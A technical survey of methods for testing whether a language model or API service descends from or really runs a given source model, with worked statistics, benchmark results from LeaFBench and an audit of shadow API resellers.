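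This kernel misses some differences because it effectively compares only how often each token appears in each position. Suppose one model answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red pear" and "green apple". Each word is as common in each position for one model as for the other, so the MMD is zero even though the models never give the same answer. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools, where this problem doesn't arise because the agent picks from a short list. A kernel that checks only whether two samples have the same situation and the same choice can therefore reveal any difference, given enough samples.

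Gao and colleagues' test is also sensitive to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, then applied the test to the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. The test detected the change more than half the time after just one pass through the training data. This sensitivity helps a customer check that they are getting the original model, but it doesn't help an owner recognise an altered copy.

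The MMD estimates a distance, so one could try to use it to measure family resemblance, but a short distance is weak evidence of descent. Gao and colleagues found that models from one developer's family tend to be close to each other, and they suggest that shared training data is the reason. Separately trained models can share training data too, so they may also be close to each other.

### One answer per prompt: the rank-based test

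Model Equality Testing sends a service the same prompts repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could notice the repetition and send those queries to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by requesting only one answer to each of 100 ordinary user prompts. They then generate 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the advertised model, which serves as the reference model.

They score every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the reference model. The token that the reference model considers likeliest at a given point has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For each prompt i, the examiner works out where the service's score s falls among the m reference scores:

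r_i = (1/m) × [number of reference scores below s + U × number equal to s]

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's score is higher than 62 of the 100 reference scores and ties with 4, r_i is between 0.62 and 0.66.

If the service runs the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so r_i is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A service that runs a different model may give answers that are surprising too often, in which case the values bunch near 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness over n prompts with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

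ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. For four prompts, the perfectly even values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.02. The values 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. The examiner compares ω² with its known distribution for evenly spread values to get a p-value, and concludes that the models differ if this is below 0.05.

The test requires a copy of the advertised model, so it only works for open-weight models. Model Equality Testing can work without one, for example by comparing a service's answers this month with its answers last month. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. *DiFR* (2025) notes that both tests only check whether the answers are statistically consistent with the reference model, and don't make the two models use the same random draws.

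Differences that have nothing to do with the weights can also cause false alarms. One service left out the space at the start of every Mistral answer, which shifted each character by one position. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged this service in every trial, but in only about 21% of trials after they restored the space. The rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials even without the correction. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that differences in the software that runs a model can also cause an MMD test to give the wrong result, even when the provider is reputable.

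### LLMmap and the nearest known model

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced in 2024, identifies a model from its answers to a handful of prompts chosen because different models tend to answer them differently. The prompts don't need a target answer. A neural network turns the answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position. The network is trained on examples to place answers from the same model close together and answers from different models far apart. The examiner then finds the known model whose position is nearest to the suspect's.

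Even a suspect unrelated to every known model will be nearest to one of them. If a suspect's distances to three known models are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1, the first is the nearest but may still be too far away to indicate a relationship. The examiner therefore needs to set a maximum distance for a match, using models of known origin. To test for descent from one particular source, the examiner can measure just the suspect's distance from that source.

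### Why random sampling blurs the comparison

Differences between runs of the same model build up quickly. Suppose that at every step a model has a 90% chance of choosing one token and a 10% chance of choosing another. Two runs choose the same token 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the chance that they agree on 20 tokens in a row is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. Once they disagree, each run continues from different text, and their outputs tend to become even less alike.

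A text comparison has to separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* that several existing methods became less accurate at higher sampling temperatures. The problem is worse for reasoning models because they write much more text.

### ZeroPrint: how answers respond to small edits

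ZeroPrint, a method from Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compares how two models' answers change when the examiner makes the same small edits to a prompt. The argument for this starts from a single unit of a neural network, with input X, weight W and output Y:

Y = f(WX + K)

In a unit with output Y = f(WX + K), the non-linear function f can map quite different values of W to similar outputs. The slope, dY/dX = W f′(WX + K), contains W as a direct factor. Under some simplifying assumptions, the slope provably carries more than four times as much Fisher information about W as the output does. Fisher information describes how precisely one can estimate a quantity from an observation. The theorem covers one unit whose slope is known exactly. A whole language model contains many units, and its slopes have to be estimated from text, so the theorem motivates the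 method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The examiner takes two code-completion prompts and makes four edited versions of each by replacing some words with others of similar meaning.
2. The examiner sends each of the 10 prompts to the model 20 times. A separate program converts every prompt and answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and the examiner averages the 20 answer embeddings for each prompt.
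3. For each edit j, the examiner calculates how far the prompt's embedding moved, Δx_j, and how far the average answer moved, Δy_j. A regression then finds the matrix J that minimises Σ‖Δy_j − JΔx_j‖² + α‖J‖². The second term favours small entries, which keeps the estimate stable.
4. The average of the matrices for the two original prompts is the model's fingerprint. The examiner compares the source's fingerprint with the suspect's by calculating the correlation between their entries.

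Step 2 averages over multiple answers to each prompt because sampling is random. The AUC was 0.607 with one answer per prompt and 0.720 with 20.

The estimate of J is still very rough, because the matrix has 768 × 768 entries, nearly 590,000, and the four edits to a prompt give only 3,072 numbers describing how the answers shifted. Since both models receive the same edits, the method in effect compares the directions in which their answers shift. Using more edits per prompt improved the results.

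### TOPF: scoring the suspect's text with known models

Token-Level Probability Fingerprinting (TOPF), Yang and colleagues' own method, handles random sampling by using the source model's token probabilities instead of comparing its text with the suspect's. The owner feeds the suspect's answer into the source model and calculates how probable each token would have been if the source had generated it. Two answers from a derivative may share hardly any wording, but the source should assign fairly high probabilities to the tokens in both. The owner needs only text from the suspect, because the probabilities come from models the owner controls.

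Predictable text isn't enough by itself, since any competent model can predict a stock phrase. The owner therefore also scores the answer with reference models that are unrelated to the source. In this invented example, the suspect's answer begins "So carry the two", and the entries are natural logarithms of each token's probability:

| Scoring model | So | carry | the | two | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
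| Source | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| Reference A | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.90 |
| Reference B | −1.4 | −1.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.00 |

Values nearer zero mean higher probabilities. The source predicts this text much better than either reference model, which suggests a relationship. Suppose a second suspect's answer has means of −0.17 under the source, −0.12 under A and −0.18 under B. The source predicts this answer even better than the first suspect's, but the reference models predict it about as well as the source does, so it is no evidence of descent.

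TOPF uses the whole pattern of log-probabilities and not only the means. For an answer y from model m to prompt x, the trace under scoring model j is

p^(m,j) = [log P_j(y_t | x, y_<t)] for t = 1, …, T

where y_t is the t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. The default length T is 1,024 tokens. Stacking the traces from the source and the reference models gives a matrix with one row per scoring model, like the table above.

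A small neural network, the encoder, converts each matrix into an embedding z. To train it, the owner collects answers from the source and the reference models (6,000 answers in the default setup, with three reference models) and minimises the following loss for each embedding:

L = −(1/|S|) Σ_(z⁺ in S) log [exp(z · z⁺/τ) / Σ_(z′ ≠ z) exp(z · z′/τ)]

S is the set of other embeddings in the training batch that come from the same model as z, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss falls as embeddings from the same model move together and those from different models move apart. After training, the owner averages each known model's embeddings to find that model's centre, c_m.

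To test a suspect, the owner sends it 20 ordinary prompts, encodes the answers in the same way and averages the embeddings to get z̄. The final score combines two quantities:

p_s = exp(κ sim(z̄, c_s)) / Σ_m exp(κ sim(z̄, c_m))

Score = p_s × sim(z̄, c_s)

Here c_s is the source's centre, sim is cosine similarity (1 for embeddings that point in the same direction) and κ controls how heavily p_s weights the closest centre. If κ is 5 and the first suspect's similarities to the source, A and B are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, then p_s is 0.88 and the score is 0.80. For the second suspect, with similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, p_s is 0.27 and the score is 0.14.

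The multiplication keeps the score low when a suspect is unlike every known model but slightly closer to the source than to the others. With similarities of 0.2, −0.5 and −0.5, p_s would be 0.94, but the score would be only 0.19. Yang and colleagues set the threshold using models of known origin, placing it midway between the average scores of derivatives and independent models.

They also measured how much each kind of alteration weakens the signal, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the source. The margin here is the average token probability under the source minus the highest average under any reference model:

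| Who wrote the answers | Margin |
|---|---|
| The source itself | 0.126 |
| Quantized copy | 0.108 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.063 |
| Merged model | −0.033 |
| Independent models | −0.045 |

The quantized copy keeps most of the margin, as a descent test requires. The merged model looks almost independent, although this part of the experiment included only one. A model trained on the source's answers would presumably also write text to which the source assigns high probability, so a high score needn't mean that the suspect has the source's weights.

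### Provenance testing: a baseline from control models

In TOPF, the threshold that separates derivatives from independent models depends on which examples the owner collected. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses a formal statistical test instead. The test gives the suspect and the source the same T short random prompts, excluding prompts such as "To be or not to" that have an obvious continuation. Each model outputs its most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

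The tester then measures the suspect's similarity to several control models, which have a similar purpose to the source but are not the suspect's ancestors. The tester accuses the suspect only if its similarity to the source, μ, is significantly higher than its similarity to every control. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the source on 46% and with three controls on 41%, 40% and 38%. A standard two-proportion test gives p-values of about 0.012, 0.003 and 0.0001.

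Running several tests increases the chance of at least one false alarm, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05. Here all three p-values fall below their thresholds, so the tester reports descent. If one control had agreed with the suspect on 43% of prompts, the p-value for that comparison would have been about 0.09 and the tester would not have reported descent.

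The correction limits the chance of mistaking a lucky choice of prompts for a real difference in similarity to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of accusing an independent developer. Two medical models trained on similar textbooks may really be more alike than either is to a general-purpose control, and testing more prompts won't change that.

Using more prompts can make accusations less reliable, because it lets the tester detect weaker similarities that have innocent causes. On a benchmark with 383 derived models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives identified from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of accusations that were correct from 95% to 92%. The choice of controls matters much more. With four randomly chosen controls instead of the full set of 57, fewer than 10% of accusations on this benchmark were correct. An accused developer would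 have good reason to ask how the tester chose the controls.

### The training-order test: an exact p-value from a shuffle

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its true derivative. Their test avoids this problem by using the order in which the source model saw its training data, which separately trained models wouldn't share even if their data were identical.

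Developers commonly shuffle their training data at random. A model tends to remember what it saw late in training slightly better than what it saw early, and its derivatives inherit this bias. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.) The owner takes a sample of training passages x_i, notes the time t_i at which the source saw each one, and calculates

φ = ρ({log P_suspect(x_i)}, {t_i})

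where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. It is positive if the suspect tends to assign higher probability to passages that the source saw later.

Suppose there are four passages, and the suspect's probabilities for them rise in the order in which the source saw them. If the suspect was developed independently, its probabilities can't depend on the owner's shuffle, so all 24 possible orders were equally likely. Only one of them matches perfectly, so the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04.

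For a larger sample, the owner can reshuffle the recorded times m times and recalculate φ each time:

p = (1 + number of reshuffles with φ at least as high as the real value) / (m + 1)

If the suspect is independent, the real order is effectively another random shuffle. With 99 reshuffles, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th (breaking ties at random), so it comes first exactly 1% of the time. The p-value is exact because the randomness comes from the owner's own shuffle, and the test requires no assumptions about how similar independent models normally are. The test also remains valid if the suspect's developer used the same data, since every reshuffle contains the same passages.

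Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate the p-value from a standard formula for rank correlations instead of doing the reshuffles. They also subtract each passage's log-probability under an independent reference model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. This subtraction cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. A badly chosen reference model makes the test less sensitive but can't cause false accusations, as long as it is independent of the training order. In provenance testing, however, a badly chosen control can lead to false accusations.

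The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of roughly 0.001 over 100,000 passages and below 10⁻²² over a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of the open Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The three Pythia derivatives with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset, but the test found no correlation with that version's order. With the original dataset's order, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁰.

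A low p-value rules out independence from the owner's training run, but it doesn't prove that the suspect model has the owner's weights. A second model that the owner trained on the same data in the same order could show the same correlation. A student model trained on the source model's answers could also show it, in principle.

An outsider also has to trust the owner's record of the order. A dishonest owner could invent an order after measuring the suspect's probabilities, by listing the passages from least to most probable. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the order before the dispute would prevent this. Many developers don't want to disclose their training data, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

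The main version of the test uses the suspect's probabilities for chosen passages. If the service doesn't provide these, the owner can estimate them roughly from text answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to detect traces of the training order in text that a suspect had already published, without querying the model. One method counts phrases that the text shares with earlier and later training data, but it needed several hundred thousand tokens even for an unaltered copy. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the source model's training on reshuffled data and checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained versions. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, though this value is approximate because an exact one would require many more retraining runs.

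## How often behavioural comparison is right

Researchers who introduce a detection method usually choose which models to test it on, so error rates in different papers are hard to compare. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench as a common test set and ran eight methods on it. In the November 2025 version of the survey, the black-box methods did much worse than the two that read a model's weights.

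### The test set

LeaFBench uses 13 open models as its sources. They come from seven families, with between 1.1 billion and 14 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama-1.1B. Six families include a base model, which has had only its main training run, and all seven include an instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to follow requests.

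The suspects are the 13 source models themselves, 52 altered models from the same families, and 84 set-ups that run an instruction-tuned model with its weights unchanged, for example under a role-playing system prompt. That makes 149 suspects in 13 categories, and pairing each one with every source gives 1,937 pairs. Going by the family lists, about 279 of the pairs are related and about 1,658 are not.

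Because most pairs are unrelated, accuracy is a poor guide. An examiner who always answered "independent" would be right about 86% of the time, while LLMmap was right 84% of the time and TRAP 82%. The AUC and the share of copies caught at a fixed false-positive rate are more informative:

| Method | What it examines | AUC | Copies caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
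| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Internal states | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | Gradients (how training would adjust the weights) | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Ordinary answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| SEF | Ordinary answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

SEF is a simple baseline of Shao and colleagues' own, which compares the average embeddings of two models' answers. TRAP has the highest AUC of the four black-box methods but catches the fewest copies at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUC takes in every possible threshold, including ones that would accuse half of all independent developers, so it can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds an accuser would need. (Shao and colleagues also cut TRAP's prompt search from 1,500 rounds to 100 to save time, though they found that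 100 were enough.)

### Most of the copies caught may be unaltered

In about 97 of the 279 related pairs (35%), the suspect model runs exactly the source's weights, sometimes with a different prompt or different sampling settings. Model Equality Testing caught 35.6% of the related pairs, about the same share as a test that recognised only the pairs with identical weights would catch.

More detailed results suggest that this is no coincidence. For suspects with a role-playing prompt, the test has a partial AUC of 0.763, counting only false-positive rates up to 5%. A test would get exactly that value if it caught every pair whose source was the instruction-tuned model the suspect was running, and no pair whose source was the base model behind it. Model Equality Testing is designed to check whether two models are identical, so it should behave roughly this way. The headline figure therefore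 provides little information about altered copies.

The results by type of alteration are weakest where the weights have changed. The figures below are AUCs, and an adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains and adds to a model:

| Alteration | Suspects | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | SEF | TRAP | HuRef (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.542 | 0.619 | 0.984 |
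| Adapter | 9 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.532 | 0.661 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 9 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.534 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Merging | 9 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.670 | 0.985 |
| "Distillation" | 7 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.516 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| General system prompt | 14 | 0.650 | 0.659 | 0.585 | 0.728 | – |
| Role-playing prompt | 14 | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.631 | 0.762 | – |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 14 | 0.680 | 0.721 | 0.632 | 0.750 | – |
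| Sampling settings | 21 | 0.679 | 0.728 | 0.618 | 0.757 | – |
| Added documents | 7 | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.568 | 0.697 | – |

In the last row, the service looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's prompt. HuRef has no entries for the last five rows because those changes do not alter the weights.

Fine-tuning is probably the alteration that matters most in practice, and three of the four black-box methods were barely better than guessing at detecting fine-tuned models. The fourth, TRAP, was somewhat better, but its partial AUC was only 0.522, where 0.5 is guessing. At the thresholds an accuser could responsibly use, TRAP would miss nearly all fine-tuned models.

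### Base models and instruction-tuned models

All four black-box methods did worse when the source was a base model. TRAP's AUC averaged 0.84 across the seven instruction-tuned sources and 0.59 across the six base models. For Model Equality Testing the averages were 0.78 and 0.54, for LLMmap 0.74 and 0.51, and for SEF 0.67 and 0.49. LLMmap's AUC for the Gemma base model was 0.257, which means that unrelated models usually resembled it more closely than related models did.

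Shao and colleagues think that instruction-tuned models are easier to recognise because they answer more predictably than base models. That is plausible, but the difference may also be due to the make-up of the test set. About 61% of related suspects run exactly the source's weights when the source is instruction-tuned, compared with about 5% when it is a base model. The comparison therefore partly measures how much easier it is to recognise an unaltered model than an altered one. An owner who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a released base model should expect results closer to the lower averages.

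### What "distillation" means in LeaFBench

Both HuRef and PDF have an AUC of 1.000 for the seven distilled models, which suggests that these models started from the source's weights. The models' names also suggest this. LeaFBench counts DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a relative of Qwen2.5-14B, and a Mistral-7B model has "distilled-from-deepseek-r1-qwen32b" in its name. In both cases the teacher was a DeepSeek model, not the source.

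The distillation results show how well each method recognises a model after someone has trained it to imitate another. The black-box AUCs of 0.515 to 0.567 suggest that this training hides a model's origins fairly thoroughly. The results don't show whether the same methods could link a student to its teacher.

### Newer methods on the same test set

Two later methods used LeaFBench, so their results are more directly comparable. ZeroPrint, which measures how answers respond to small edits to a prompt, had an AUC of 0.720 and caught 36.6% of copies at a 1% false-positive rate. Shao and colleagues limited it to 200 queries per model. Increasing the edits per prompt from 4 to 14 tripled the number of queries and raised the AUC to 0.778.

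In *SetPrint* (November 2026), Han, Kang and colleagues improved on this without increasing the number of queries. They edited code-completion prompts by adding typing errors and recorded how each edit shifted each model's answers. They then subtracted each model's average shift, which left the part specific to each edit, and compared what remained between the two models. When they shuffled the suspect's shifts so that each was compared with the source's response to a different edit, the AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494. The method therefore depends on the two models reacting alike to the same edit.

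SetPrint caught 40.3% of copies at a 1% false-positive rate. Han and colleagues also ran a classifier based on LLM DNA, another black-box method, which had a higher AUC (0.806) but caught only 29.2%. These are the best black-box results on LeaFBench in the two papers. SetPrint's detection rate is only about five percentage points higher than a test could achieve by recognising only unaltered models.

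### Why results from other test sets look better

TOPF, which scores a suspect's text with the source's token probabilities, has much higher figures, but Yang and colleagues measured them on their own test set in November 2026. The first three sources below are reasoning models:

| Source model | AUC | Copies caught at a 3% false-positive rate | Accuracy with a preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
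| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.946 | 92.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.961 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.987 | 90.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.822 | 54.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 100% | 89.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.985 | 86.7% | 89.6% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, every derivative scored above every independent model, yet about one verdict in nine was wrong. To measure accuracy, Yang and colleagues chose a threshold using 70% of the models and applied it to the rest, and a threshold that suits one group may not suit another.

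The results also depend heavily on the source model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TRAP had an AUC of 0.875, better than TOPF. Merging can also make a copy harder to detect. The one merged model descended from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored lower than most unrelated models, so the AUC for merged models from that source was 0.114.

TOPF's 0.946 and SetPrint's 0.776 come from different test sets, so the 0.17 difference can't be attributed to the methods alone. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, HuRef's AUC was 1.000 on LeaFBench but between 0.903 and 0.908 on Yang and colleagues' test set, even though the two sets share most of the altered models for those three sources. The quantized copies use a different 4-bit format in each set, which may account for some of the drop.

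TRAP's false-positive rate varies even more. In the TRAP paper, other models hardly ever gave the preset number. When Hu and colleagues tested TRAP against LLMPrint, with Llama-3-8B as the source, TRAP wrongly flagged 50% of independent post-trained models and 59% of independent quantized ones, while LLMPrint flagged none. Much of the difference between TRAP's results must come from how each team set up the test and chose the threshold.

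A method's score also depends on which independent models are in the test set. LeaFBench treats Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated, although they come from the same developer. A test set without such pairs is easier. Changing the prompts can also change a score by more than the difference between two methods. ZeroPrint's AUC on LeaFBench was 0.720 with code-completion prompts but 0.622 with questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

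TOPF's detection rates allow three times as many false accusations as the LeaFBench figures do, so someone would have to run both methods on the same pairs with the same error limit to find out which is better. All the models in these tests are small compared with leading commercial systems. The largest source model in the TOPF and LeaFBench experiments has about 20 billion weights.

### How much an alarm is worth

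The share of correct accusations depends on how common copying is among the services tested, as well as on the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of accusations are correct.

Suppose an owner checks 1,000 services, of which 10 run copies of the source model. The owner uses a test that catches 35.6% of copies at a 1% false-positive rate, as Model Equality Testing did on LeaFBench. On average, the test will flag 3.6 of the 10 copies and 9.9 of the 990 independent services, so roughly one in four flagged services will be a copy.

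An alarm here has a likelihood ratio of 35.6 (0.356 / 0.01), which is strong evidence, but with starting odds of 10 to 990 it still leaves the odds below even.

The owner could use a stricter threshold or require a second test. The table below shows the effect on the same 1,000 services:

| Procedure | Copies flagged (of 10) | Independent services flagged (of 990) | Share of alarms that are right |
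|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 3.6 | 9.9 | 26% |
| Stricter threshold | 2.5 | 1.0 | 72% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 1.3 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Two tests with overlapping errors | 2.5 | 3.0 | 46% |
| Black-box test, then HuRef | 3.4 | 0.1 | 97% |

The second row assumes that the stricter threshold catches 25% of copies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LeaFBench is too small to confirm such a low rate, because 0.1% of its unrelated pairs is fewer than two. If a test flags none of n independent models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 models unrelated to the source and to one another, and LeaFBench has only seven families.

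The third row applies if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. But a sibling model trained on similar data could easily cause a false alarm in both. The fourth row applies if the second test confirms 70% of the true alarms and 30% of the false ones, in which case more than half of the remaining alarms are wrong. Two tests that both compare writing style are likely to share false alarms in this way, while a test based on style and one based on the order of the training data should share far fewer.

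The last row uses HuRef's LeaFBench figures and assumes that HuRef's errors are independent of the black-box test's. This combination is by far the best, but the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights to run HuRef.

Testing fewer services is a more practical improvement. If other evidence has narrowed the list to 40, including all 10 copies, the original test flags 3.6 copies and 0.3 independent services on average, so about 92% of the flagged services are copies. Nikolić and colleagues similarly found that 90% to 95% of their provenance test's accusations were correct, but 383 of the 531 models in the larger of their two test sets were derivatives. That share of correct accusations would be lower in a market where copies are rare.

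A negative result changes the odds much less. Of the roughly 986 services that the original test clears, 6.4 run copies, so a negative result lowers the chance that a service runs a copy only from 1% to 0.65%. Shao and colleagues report that an operator who tries to hide a copy can defeat many current black-box methods.

### Comparing one suspect with many sources

False alarms also accumulate when an examiner compares one suspect model with many possible sources. If a test has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, comparing a model with 50 unrelated candidates produces at least one false match about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

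Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, address this by considering all the candidates together. They give the suspect and every candidate the same prompts and measure the distance between each candidate's answers and the suspect's. They then use a permutation test, which shuffles the distances among the candidates, to check whether the closest candidate stands out from the group by more than chance would explain. If it does, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate stands out.

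When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the list contained both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The experiments used 100,000 short prompts and models with at most 3 billion weights. With fewer prompts, the lists were longer or less reliable, although in some settings 15,000 were enough.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the chance that the list includes every true ancestor is at least 95% (or another level that the examiner chooses). This guarantee doesn't limit how many unrelated models the list also includes. The researchers found that larger pools were more likely to contain similar models from the true source's family. They see the list mainly as a first screening before more expensive checks, such as expert examination.

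The other candidates also set the baseline for what counts as unusually close. If many of them descend from the true source, they will all be close to the suspect, so the source may not stand out. Nikolić and colleagues warn of the same problem with control models.

Qiu and colleagues propose using the p-value from the first round as a "non-infringement score", which averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor in the pool. But a high score means only that no candidate stood out. A heavily altered copy could also score high, as could a copy of a model that the examiner didn't include.

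## Checking which model a service really runs

Model substitution means selling access to one model but running another. Unauthorised resale means selling access to a developer's model without permission, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Either can happen without the other, since an unauthorised reseller may send every request to the real model, and an authorised one may run a cheaper model instead.

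When a service says which model it runs, the customer wants to know whether that is true. This differs from a copying dispute, in which an owner suspects that a service is hiding its model's origin. The named model's developer also has reasons to check, since its terms normally forbid resale, a poor substitute harms its reputation, and buyers may use resold access to collect training data. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Anthropic's model Claude.

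A service can also run an expensive model under another name. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic claims that Chinese AI labs secretly sent their customers' prompts to Claude and passed off the answers as their own.

### An audit of unofficial services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that use the seller's own credentials to sell access to closed models in restricted regions and don't say publicly where they send requests. The researchers started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences, then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, repeating the search until they found no new ones. They found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who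 didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so there were 24 endpoints, counting each model on each service as one. The researchers used LLMmap to compare each endpoint's answers with a reference list of 60 models. An endpoint failed if the nearest model on the list wasn't the advertised one. If the nearest model was correct but the endpoint's distance from it was more than 1.25 times the official version's, they recorded a substantial deviation. For example, the official GPT-5-mini had a distance of 14.57, which set the limit at 18.2. Service A exceeded it at 18.63, and service E stayed within it at 16.01.

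Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three (12.50%) deviated substantially. These are the failures:

| Advertised model | Service | Nearest model on the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | A and E | Gemini-2.5-flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
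| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

In only four of the 11 mismatches did the service appear to run a small open model from another developer, which is the substitution customers would fear most. In another four, it appeared to run a more expensive model from the same developer, which a dishonest seller would usually have little reason to supply. Service A may be an exception, because it charged more for Gemini-2.0-flash than for Gemini-2.5-flash. The two mismatches between DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat may come from a setting, since these are the thinking and non-thinking modes of one model. The rate of fraud could therefore be well below the 45.83% mismatch rate.

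To check their methods, Zhang and colleagues set up six services of their own, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged honest services 4.67% of the time and missed substitutes 18.67% of the time. If the 3% rate applied to the real services, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But the rate is probably higher for resellers that add their own prompts or change the settings, since the honest services in this check did neither.

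### What a difference shows and what a match shows

According to Zhang and colleagues, a difference in accuracy, speed or wording shows only that a service doesn't reproduce the official version, not why. If the answers also match those of another specific model, that is evidence that the service substituted that model, but not proof. They call such a match evidence of a "deceptive model claim", but they define the term so that it doesn't imply the seller intended to deceive.

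A large gap in benchmark scores doesn't prove that a service runs a different model from the one it advertises. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the official version of Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% and the three services averaged about 37%, yet LLMmap identified all three endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. The three services' scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier.

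A match is more convincing when other evidence points to the same substitute model. Service H's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and Model Equality Testing found that its answers differed from the official version's on both benchmarks used. Its accuracy also fell sharply on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as expected if the service were running Qwen2.5-7B. That model scored 3.33% when the researchers tested it directly, compared with 14.44% for the official GPT-4o-mini.

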